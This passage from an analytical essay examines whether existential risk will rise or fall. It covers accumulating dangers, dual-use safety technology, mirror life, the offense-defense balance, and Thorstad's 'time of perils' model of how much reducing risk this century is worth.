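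Nobody has measured either N or p. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, which is some evidence that p is above zero for mass killing. But few people want to kill everyone, and even fewer have the skill to do it. In the laboratory trial of 2025, hardly any novices completed the central tasks, with or without AI, so a million capable people is an assumption about the future. The model is more useful for judging how sensitive the risk is to access than for estimating how large the risk will be.

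### Dangers that remain

New dangers usually add to old ones. People still live with nuclear weapons while they worry about engineered diseases, and they will probably still know how to make both when they face the next danger.

State risks accumulate even if no invention is worse than the one before it. Suppose that each century adds one standing danger, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in every century it lasts. The risk is then 2% in the first century, about 18% in the tenth and about 50% in the thirty-fifth.

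Transition risks don't accumulate in the same way. If one new technology arrives every century and each carries a 2% danger only when it arrives, the risk stays at 2% per century. After ten centuries, the cumulative risk is about 18%, compared with about 67% if every danger remains. The risk per century rises only if transitions become more frequent or more dangerous.

State risks can also end. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when someone discovers a dangerous technique and closes when protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to use the technique. The danger to the ozone layer from CFCs, the refrigerant gases on Sagan's list, began to ease after governments agreed to replace them. If one new danger arrives each century and lasts about three centuries, about three are present at any time and the risk levels off near 6%.

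Accumulating dangers raise the risk without limit only if some of them are permanent or new ones keep arriving at an increasing rate. Bostrom thinks the danger from nuclear weapons may be permanent, because there may be no technology that can protect against them. A ban would help, but people would still know how to build a bomb, and they could rediscover how even after a collapse of civilisation.

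### Safety technology that is itself dangerous

As Nielsen recounts, refrigerator manufacturers switched to CFCs for safety, because the ammonia in early refrigerators sometimes leaked and killed people. The switch removed an obvious danger to a few households but created a hidden danger to the whole planet.

Asteroid deflection is the standard example in the debate about existential risk. In the 1990s, Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. *High risk, low reward* uses the example to show that money and research don't always make people safer. People can store food in case of an impact, but full protection would require the ability to deflect large asteroids. Thorstad reports that leading pessimists, including Ord, oppose research into deflection because people would probably use the technology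 for mining and weapons. Those uses would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

The natural chance of an impact by an asteroid at least five kilometres across is only about 1 in 60,000 per century. Even a perfect defence against these asteroids would make humanity less safe if it created a greater chance that someone would steer one into the Earth. But an impact large enough to threaten humanity would probably kill the people who caused it. No government would gain from one, so the danger would come mainly from accidents and from the few people who want everyone to die.

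The example shows that safety research does not always reduce risk. But it is persuasive largely because the natural danger is so small that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh it. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If that is right, a new vaccine technology that removed most of that risk would be worth having even if it carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of its own.

Missile defences can also give a country a reason to attack. A shield too weak to stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise attack. The country with the shield might then be tempted to strike first, and its enemy, fearing this, might strike before it does. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives anti-ballistic missiles as an example of defensive technology that can be highly destabilising.

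### Mirror life

All these arguments concern technologies that might exist one day, and mirror bacteria are an unusually specific example. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth generally uses only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a synthetic organism made from the opposite forms.

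In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They are concerned that mirror bacteria could resist many of the ways in which immune systems fight infection. Two of them explain in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that such organisms could be possible within 10 to 30 years and could pose an extraordinary threat. If they are right, a technology worse than most existing ones is already foreseeable. Bacteria also reproduce, so people could not simply end the danger after a release.

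The case is also evidence against fatalism. People understood the dangers on Sagan's list only after creating them, but here scientists identified a possible danger at least a decade before anyone could create it. Some of those who signed the warning had spent years working towards the technology. The group planned meetings at several universities, including Manchester and the National University of Singapore, to examine its findings and discuss precautions.

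Restraint is easier with mirror life than it will be with some other technologies, because mirror life doesn't exist yet and no army or industry depends on it. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, but fear of a German bomb soon led the American government to build its own, and the Soviet Union tested one four years after the first American explosions. A published warning also doesn't bind anyone. If the necessary tools become cheap, restraint by a few specialists will no longer be enough, and every later generation will have to choose restraint again.

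### Attack and defence as both grow

Whether protection can keep pace with destructive power depends partly on the balance between attack and defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They measured it by comparing what a defender spends with the minimum an attacker would need to spend to expect a given degree of success.

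Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, increasing both sides' spending by the same proportion helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. An attacker can use new resources to exploit places the defender has left uncovered, but few of these remain once both sides are spending a lot.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a country that builds a wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the shorter wall. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

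The same thing can happen with software, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker will know of nine unfixed flaws on average. If each finds half, the number rises to 25. It falls back to nine at 90% and to one at 99%.

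This is encouraging for protection in general, but less so for protection against existential catastrophe. In the last case, an attacker who needs only one open flaw would still have a 63% chance of finding one. That chance would not fall to about 10% until each side found 99.9% of the flaws.

The result also doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it may apply to defence against swarms of drones but probably not to missile defence. The literature review *Offense defense balance* (2025) presents their view as a conjecture that growing resources will favour defence in many cases. This describes the later stage fairly, but Garfinkel and Dafoe don't claim that every conflict will reach it.

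Their main models describe more of the same kind of attack, which is their most important limit for Thorstad's objection. A new invention can create new gaps in defences. If new technologies arrive before people have finished defending against old ones, the world could spend most of its time in the stage that favours attackers. The models also leave out disasters without an attacker, such as Bostrom's accidental catastrophes or the combined effect of many small harms.

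*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that a technology has no fixed tendency to favour attack or defence, and that its effect depends mainly on strategy and politics. The essay makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology, where it describes some defensive work as very promising. Pessimists fear these two technologies most, so the exception covers much of the risk. If the essay is right about other technologies, progress in engineering cannot replace good decisions by governments.

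### Whether people can supply enough safety

Nielsen treats safety as something a society can supply more or less of. Over the past four centuries, science has greatly increased what one person can do, yet violence between people has declined. He thinks institutions and habits of cooperation may have improved fast enough to outweigh the growth in destructive power. This history therefore does not support a simple rule that more power means more harm.

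Markets supply some kinds of safety well. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, lost its market after a series of crashes, and other manufacturers learned from its failure. Passengers could see the danger and choose other planes. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people, as it was with asbestos and leaded petrol.

Governments can sometimes fill the gap, as when every member of the United Nations ratified the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Nielsen's account suggests that self-interest helped, because DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade and stood to profit from the change. He also sees a pattern in the responses to nuclear weapons, pollution and ozone loss: the worse people expect a threat to be, the better they respond.

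That pattern is encouraging for existential risk, but it depends on people agreeing about a danger before it strikes, because nobody can learn from an extinction the way aircraft makers could learn from crashes. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed about the risk from AI after months of discussion, and Nielsen himself sees enormous barriers to agreement about AI. Mirror life is a more hopeful example, because at least the scientists who signed the warning about it agree on the danger.

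Some dangers may also be impossible to defend against. Whether a technique is a recipe for ruin often depends on what else people have already invented. A disease that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune, and the danger from missiles depends on whether a working shield comes before or after them. But Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies exist. The only protection would be to avoid the branch of science that leads to them. His clearest example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously.

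Nielsen doesn't expect the problem of safety to have a final solution, because a civilisation has to keep supplying enough safety for each new technology it develops. If he is right, even a very successful century of risk management would not by itself end the danger, because the next century would bring new inventions to manage.

### What follows without a premise about management

The same growth in destructive power could raise risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much protection grows. Suppose destructive power grows tenfold from a point where risk is 20% a century, the pessimist's estimate. By a crude calculation, risk would stay at about 20% if protection also grew tenfold, roughly double to 40% if protection grew only fivefold, and fall to about 2% if protection grew a hundredfold.

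Extrapolating from present technology therefore cannot establish that risk will rise unless Thorstad adds the premise that protection will lag behind. That premise has some support. Nuclear weapons have been a danger for eighty years without an adequate defence, attackers may need to find only one gap, and markets neglect harms that fall on everyone. But the responses to CFCs and mirror life show that people can sometimes act in time, and nobody has a good way to weigh a few successes against a few failures. Thorstad words this step cautiously, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

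The extrapolation does show that waiting alone will not make humanity safe. If protection only keeps pace with destructive power, the risk stays at 20%, so a pessimist who expects humanity to have a very long future must also expect protection to get far ahead and stay there.

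## How far and how soon risk would have to fall

Even if protection outpaces destructive power, risk might fall too little or too late to save the astronomical value thesis. A simple arithmetical model shows why. Ord devised the basic model and published a brief version as an appendix to *The Precipice*. Tom Adamczewski wrote a longer exposition in 2017 but credits Ord with the model. *High risk, low reward* extends the model and uses it against the pessimists.

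### The Simple Model

The model has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk per century is always r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Suppose r is 20%. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving this century, so this century contributes 0.8v to the expected value of the future. The next century contributes 0.64v and the one after that 0.512v. Each term is 0.8 times the one before, and the infinite series adds up to 4v. For any level of risk r, the sum is v(1 − r)/r.

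Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%. Humanity must survive this century to reach any later one, so every term in the series grows in the same proportion, and the total rises from 4v to 4.1v. The programme is worth 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century.

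If the risk were 2% instead, the future would be worth 49v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise that to 49.1v, again a gain of 0.1v. A higher risk makes the programme more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but it also shortens the future that the programme saves, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the programme cuts the risk r by a fraction f, it has a chance fr of preventing a catastrophe, and the future it would save is worth v/r. Its expected value is therefore fv, whatever the risk.

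Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of a hundred years of life for all humanity. That is still an enormous amount of good, but real programmes may have tiny effects. In Thorstad's example, cutting the risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

### Three repairs that fail

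The pessimist's case is even weaker if we compare cuts of equal percentage points, which one might think fairer because halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. Cutting the risk r by f percentage points, with both written as decimals, is worth fv/r. A cut from 20% to 19% is therefore worth 0.05v, while a cut from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. The most a cut can be worth is still v, because f cannot exceed r.

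A second repair allows for later centuries being worth more than this one, because they may have more people living longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth under three patterns of growth in the value of a century.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (the tenth century is worth 10v) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
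| Quadratic (the tenth is worth 100v) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic (the tenth is worth 1,000v) | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth helps the pessimist, but it helps the optimist far more, because at 20% risk per century humanity will probably die out before the most valuable centuries arrive. Cubic growth would make sense if settlers spread through space in every direction at a constant speed. Thorstad advises caution about this assumption, since demographers expect the human population to shrink and the settlers would have to start soon. Nobody in this debate has said exactly how much value counts as astronomical. Some people might be impressed by 60v, the value of six thousand years of human life at its present level, but it is a very small fraction of what the optimist gets from the same assumption about growth.

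The last repair is to suppose that a programme could lower the risk in every future century. With r at 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths raises it to 49v. Vastly larger gains would require a programme that nearly eliminated existential risk forever, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do so. Institutions founded today might last several centuries, but even if they removed all risk for N centuries, the gain would be only Nv.

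### The formula for a time of perils

The remaining option is to suppose that the risk will fall for other reasons. Assume it stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a post-peril level, r_l. By the same sum as before, humanity's future after reaching safety would be worth v(1 − r_l)/r_l, which Thorstad calls V_SAFE. If r_l is 0.01%, V_SAFE is 9,999v.

A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f has a chance fr of preventing a catastrophe. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), before it can enjoy a future worth V_SAFE. Multiplying these together gives

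f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE.

The full formula has one more term, fv[1 − (1 − r)^N], for the good humanity gains during the dangerous period. This term is always less than fv, so the case for astronomical value depends almost entirely on the first term.

With a 10% cut, a risk of 20%, a two-century perilous period and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the main term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v. The next table shows how quickly that value falls when the perilous period is longer or the later risk is higher.

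| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The text of the article attaches the figure of 160v to a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but its table and its formula give it for 0.01%.)

As long as the main term dominates, a tenfold drop in post-peril risk makes the programme about ten times as valuable. Each extra century of danger cuts the value by a fifth, so ten extra centuries roughly cancel a tenfold drop in risk. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the level of post-peril risk hardly matters, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving that long.

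In the bottom row of the table, total risk would have to fall from the pessimist's 20% a century to 0.01%, a factor of two thousand. That is no higher than Ord's estimate of the risk from nature alone. Unless people also reduced natural risks, they would have to eliminate nearly all the danger from war, engineered disease, AI and everything invented later.

The formula also implies that pessimism lowers the value of a proportional cut in risk, as Thorstad claims, only when the perilous period is long. Suppose again that post-peril risk is 0.01% and the programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, the programme is worth 160v at a risk of 20% and about 20v at a risk of 2%, so pessimism makes it eight times as valuable. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the programme is worth 3v at 20% and about 14v at 2%, so pessimism lowers its value.

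Thorstad compares humanity's situation with one person's. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but would probably live a long and happy life if you reached Monday, you should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. If you faced the same daily risk for a whole year, you would be almost certain to die whatever you did, so you would do better to make your remaining days as happy as possible. The year is an extreme case, because it has 365 dangerous periods and the chance of surviving them all is less than one in a billion billion billion. A perilous period of five or ten centuries, with a 20% risk in each century, would fall between the two cases, with a chance of survival of about 33% or 11%.

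All these figures assume that the risk is certain to fall if humanity lasts long enough. Anyone who gives the fall only a small probability has to scale the figures down.

### What Ord's two guesses imply

Ord estimates a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century and even odds that humanity never suffers one. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 40% for all of the time after this century. The chance of surviving this century is five in six, so the chance of surviving everything afterwards must be 60% for the two to multiply to a half.

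At one in six per century, the cumulative risk would reach that 40% in less than three more centuries. So if the risk stays at its present level and then drops suddenly, the perilous period must last less than four centuries, even if later risk is zero. Ord's guesses would also fit a gradual decline in which the risk falls by about a quarter every century.

The guesses also set a strict limit on later risk. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, the total risk over the rest of human history can be at most about 28%. Spread evenly over a million years, that is about 1 in 30,000 per century, a third of the lowest figure in Thorstad's table. It is also lower than Ord's estimate of natural risk, so later generations would have to protect themselves from asteroids and volcanoes as well as from human-caused dangers. If humanity lasted for hundreds of millions of years, the risk per century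 would have to be hundreds of times lower still.

This shows how far and how soon Ord must expect the risk to fall, but it is not evidence that the risk will fall that far.

### Objections to the model

One weakness of the model is that it holds post-peril risk constant. At 0.01% a century, humanity lasts about a million years on average and eventually dies out with probability 1. Critics find this odd, because engineers have made aircraft and computers much more reliable, and a civilisation trying hard to survive might keep improving too. If the risk kept falling fast enough, humanity would have a real chance of never suffering a catastrophe, and V_SAFE could be far more than 9,999v.

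That would make a safe future more valuable without making it more likely. With fifty dangerous centuries, V_SAFE would have to be about 450 million v before a 10% cut in risk was worth 160v again. At today's value per century, that means 45 billion years of human life. Thorstad replied to his critics that the decline in risk would have to be fast and go on indefinitely, and that anyone who expects this should explain what will cause it.

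A more serious objection is that value might rise suddenly instead of slowly. Suppose that two centuries from now humanity spreads through space, and that every century afterwards is worth a billion times as much as this one. Some critics think that factor is modest, given how little of the sun's energy people use today. By the same reasoning as before, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 64 million v even if the risk stayed at 20% forever, so the pessimist would not need to assume a time of perils.

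Thorstad's argument depends on the level of risk and on how valuable the future can become, and how soon. His best defence is that forecasts of a huge population are usually estimates of how many people a region could support, not how many will live there. He cites the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who extended present fertility trends. If women settle at an average of 1.66 births each, only about twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. But present trends may not last for centuries, and we can learn little from forecasts about human families about the number of digital minds, if people ever create them.

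Risk would have to be low even if humanity expanded quickly into space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a humanity that begins settling the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health only if the later risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changed one assumption, so that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, and the threshold fell to about 0.15% a century.

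### Other paths for risk and value

Rethink Priorities published two reports in 2023 that test the argument under a wider range of assumptions. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* measures time in years instead of centuries, so that the model can handle measures whose effects wear off quickly. A law that restricts AI computing power might last only until the next election, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures will reduce risk for more than about fifty years, because politics and technology change and because someone else would often have done the same thing later.

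The report compares four paths for risk, which can stay constant, drop once after a time of perils, return for a second dangerous period, or decline gradually. The table gives the value of cutting risk by one part in ten thousand for five years, in units of one year of human life at its present value. In the last column, value grows explosively and then levels off at a very high ceiling.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Rapid growth to a ceiling |
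|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One time of perils | 0.009 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

With constant value, a time of perils makes the measure about 18 times as valuable as it would be if risk never fell. If there is a time of perils, replacing constant value with cubic growth multiplies the measure's value by about six million. Low risk and growing value reinforce each other because only a long-lived civilisation has centuries of growth. The last column supports the objection about a sudden leap, since this tiny, short-lived cut is worth 180 years of human life even if risk never falls.

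A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth. The time of perils hypothesis can therefore be wrong in its details and still support much the same conclusion, as long as the later danger is also brief. A gradual decline in risk hardly improves on constant risk if value is constant. That result depends on the rate of decline Muñoz Morán chose, but it fits Thorstad's table, which shows that a slow fall in risk may come too late to help.

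These numbers depend on many assumptions. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) lists 18 premises that may lie behind one popular version of the argument, in which advanced AI ends the time of perils. Besides premises about risk, they include the claims that future lives will be good, that humanity will meet no hostile aliens, and that the good of future people counts for almost as much as the good of people alive now. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%.

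Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously. The premises are correlated, since an AI able to prevent one kind of catastrophe could probably prevent others, and a weaker version of the argument might not need some of them. The calculation is still a useful check on confidence. If the premises were independent, each would need a probability of about 96% for the whole set to have a 50% chance of being true.

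### Calculations that take the fall for granted

Some well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk rest on an unstated assumption that risk will fall. Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives in total. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8).

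Thorstad objects that this works only for cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk in an average century would have to be below about two in a million. The pessimist's estimate for this century is about a hundred thousand times higher. Later generations would have to make most of that reduction. Each would have to make sacrifices for people not yet born, and no generation could punish a later one for failing to do so.

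But the objection is much weaker if there is a time of perils. Ord guesses that if humanity survives this century, it has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then raise the chance of a long future by 60% of that amount, and Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives would fall only to sixty million. His estimate is therefore too high by a huge factor only for someone who doesn't believe that the risk will soon fall.

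Background risk, the danger from sources a programme does not affect, causes a similar problem. People saved from an engineered plague may die in a nuclear war instead. A 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its present level. They assumed ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three models, each year of life saved cost between $18 and $50.

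Thorstad repeated the calculation with a total existential risk of 20% a century, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life saved. When he also assumed that the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost reached $35,000 to $100,000. Under the same assumption, but with a total risk of 1% a century, the cost would be $1,800 to $5,000. Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. These comparisons assume that risk stays constant, so a fall in risk after this century would make the programme much more cost-effective.

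### The case that counts only people now alive

Governments could have good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophe even if the astronomical value thesis is false. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method the American government already uses to judge road safety and pollution rules. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, whether or not humanity later recovers.

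Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, 10% and 3% over the next hundred years, and add his 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, from which humanity might recover. They combine these into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

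They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The measures include better protective equipment, vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, arms control, and AI safety research. They assume the whole set would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at $7 million or more, which makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, cautiously assuming that the government pays at once and the benefits come only at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to people already alive, so counting only them, the benefit is about $517 billion.

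The 0.1 percentage points are the weakest part of the argument, because Shulman and Thornley do not derive the figure. They ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The benefit to living Americans would still cover the cost at 0.08 points but not at 0.05. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic. They also point out that the measures against pandemics may pay for themselves even if there were no extinction risk. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

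This argument is stronger when present risk is higher. If the chance of a global catastrophe were a tenth of what Ord's figures suggest, and the same measures removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the programme would not be worth its cost to the United States. The calculation does not depend on how long the future lasts, so the argument in *High risk, low reward* barely affects it.

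Cost-benefit analysis does not support everything that believers in the astronomical value thesis might want, such as government-built refuges where people would live permanently cut off from the rest of the world, trained to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Shulman and Thornley think refuges would do little for the present generation, and that a democratic government should pay for them only if voters care enough about the distant future to want them. They estimate that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first.

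## How sure one must be that risk will fall

A programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v if the risk is certain to fall from 20% to 0.01% after two centuries. Few pessimists are certain of that. Several of Thorstad's critics reply that pessimists don't have to be certain, because a safe future would last so long that even a modest chance of reaching it would make the programme very valuable.

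### Even odds of a very long future

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit study of catastrophe prevention, made this reply in 2022 in a comment on someone else's essay. Thorstad had posted the popular version of his argument on the EA Forum that August, and a reader copied Shulman's comment into the discussion there.

Shulman expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, mainly because technology will protect people from disease, war and hostile AI. He puts the chance of reaching a stable state with such low risk at more than 50%. He thinks the risk in that state would be about one in a million per century, roughly the chance of meeting an alien civilisation.

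If the risk falls to one in a million per century, a civilisation lasts 100 million years on average. If the chance of reaching that level of safety is only 50%, the expected lifespan is still 50 million years, which is close to 100 million on a logarithmic scale (7.7 against 8, in powers of ten). Even a 1% chance gives an expected lifespan of about a million years, compared with four centuries if the risk stays at 20% per century forever. To deny that humanity's expected future is long, a sceptic would have to be more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach safety. Shulman doubts that even 50% confidence in such a failure would be justified.

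These lifespans are averages, and they are a poor guide to what will probably happen. With a 1% chance of safety, 99 civilisations out of 100 would probably die out within a few dozen centuries, and the hundredth would account for nearly all of the average. The astronomical value thesis is a claim about expected value, so the average is the right figure for testing it. But someone who is unwilling to stake much on a 1% chance won't find the argument persuasive.

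### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

Shulman relies on a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, and the discount rate is the rate at which that weight shrinks each year. Weitzman concluded that when we don't know the right rate, the effective rate approaches the lowest one we consider plausible as we look further ahead.

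The same mathematics applies to extinction. Suppose the risk per century is constant but unknown, and that we give probability p₁ to a rate r₁, probability p₂ to a rate r₂, and so on. The chance of surviving t centuries is then

p₁(1 − r₁)^t + p₂(1 − r₂)^t + …

Every term shrinks as t grows, but the term with the lowest rate shrinks most slowly and eventually makes up almost the whole sum. Doubt about the low rate reduces the sum by a fixed factor that does not compound from century to century.

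For example, suppose we are equally confident that the risk is always 20% and that it is always 0.1%.

| Centuries survived | Chance of surviving that long | Constant risk that would give the same chance | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 10% |
| 5 | 66% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 55% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 50% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

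The average risk at the start is 10%. If we knew the risk was 10% in every century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about 1 in 38,000. Because we are unsure what the risk is, the chance of surviving that long is 45%.

Economists have argued about Weitzman's result since 2004, when Christian Gollier showed that a small change in method reverses it. Weitzman averaged a project's present value over the possible rates. If we instead average its value at a future date, the effective rate rises towards the highest plausible rate. Most participants now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about the reasons. The puzzle matters less for extinction, because there we average the chance of survival, and averaging chances over rival hypotheses is ordinary probability theory.

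### Long survival as evidence of low risk

The last column of the table illustrates a related argument, which one of Thorstad's readers made in the same discussion. Most civilisations that survive 79 centuries faced a risk below 10% per century all along, rather than facing a 10% risk each time and repeatedly getting lucky. Their risk in the eightieth century is therefore probably low too.

The reader compared this with basketball. If we expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, it was probably better than we thought rather than lucky all season. A model that treats every game as a separate 30% chance leaves out that possibility and makes surprising seasons look almost impossible. By the reader's calculation, such a model gave three of the thirty NBA teams less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning as many games as they did that year.

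In the example above, twenty safe centuries lower the estimated risk from 10% to about 0.3%, although the true risk never changes. The survivors have learned that they probably live under the lower rate. Under the time of perils hypothesis, by contrast, the risk itself will fall.

The argument is still a good reason not to extrapolate from one estimate, because a pessimist's figure of 20% may be an average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 39.9% every century or 0.1% every century would put this century's risk at 20%, but would give humanity a 49% chance of surviving twenty centuries. Someone sure that the risk is always 20% would give it a 1% chance.

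The selection argument has a limit over long periods, which participants also raised in a discussion of *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an EA Forum post about uncertain rates. One participant observed that uncertainty about the risk makes the expected lifetime of civilisation longer, possibly much longer. Another replied that such models don't suit long timescales, because the underlying risk changes. Twenty safe centuries would be good evidence about the dangers people had already faced, but much weaker evidence about something invented in the twenty-first.

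### Why a long expected future is not enough

A long expected future doesn't by itself make a safety programme valuable. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at every constant level of risk, so it is still worth fv on average when we are uncertain which level is correct. That uncertainty greatly lengthens humanity's expected future without changing the value of the reduction.

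The next table shows why, for a programme that cuts the risk by a tenth.

| Constant risk | Risk removed this century | Value of the future saved | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | 1,000v | 0.1v |

The two middle columns offset each other exactly, so averaging them separately and multiplying the results gives the wrong answer. The average cut in risk is about 1 percentage point and the average future is worth about 500v, which would make the programme worth about 5v, fifty times the correct value. One participant in the 2022 discussion warned that this mistake combines the risk reduction from permanently dangerous worlds with the long future from permanently safe ones.

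The result is different for a programme that removes a fixed number of percentage points, which is worth fv/r. Removing 0.01 points is worth 0.0005v if the risk is 20% and 0.1v if it is 0.1%. The average of the two is about 0.05v, nearly all of it from the low-risk case. That is about fifty times the value of the same cut if we knew the risk was 10%. But most safety measures are more like proportional cuts. A vaccine programme can prevent only pandemics that would otherwise have happened, so it removes less risk in a safer world.

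For most programmes, then, the pessimist needs some credence (degree of confidence) that the present risk is large but the future will still be long. The time of perils hypothesis combines these two claims. Shulman's argument does too, because he expects civilisation to reach safety after a dangerous period, but the selection argument alone does not.

### How small a probability is enough

Thorstad's formula for a time of perils makes it possible to calculate how much credence the pessimist needs, although the calculation that follows is not his. Suppose we give credence p to a perilous period of two centuries followed by a low post-peril risk, and the remaining credence to a risk of 20% forever. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160v if the post-peril risk is 0.01%, and 0.1v if the risk never falls. Its expected value is therefore about

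160pv + 0.1(1 − p)v.

A credence of 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600, is enough to double the baseline of 0.1v. The last column of the table replaces the 0.01% with Shulman's one in a million.

| Credence in the fall | Value if post-peril risk is 0.01% | Value if it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12v | 1.7v |
| 0.1% | 0.26v | 16v |
| 1% | 1.7v | 160v |
| 10% | 16v | 1,600v |
| 50% | 80v | 8,000v |

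The critics are right that the time of perils hypothesis can be improbable and still account for most of a programme's value. But that value can be small even if the hypothesis doubles it. At a credence of 0.06%, the programme is worth 0.2v, or twenty years of human life at its present level, which is not astronomical. If the post-peril risk is 0.01% and every century has the same value, the programme is worth at most 160v, however confident one is in the hypothesis.

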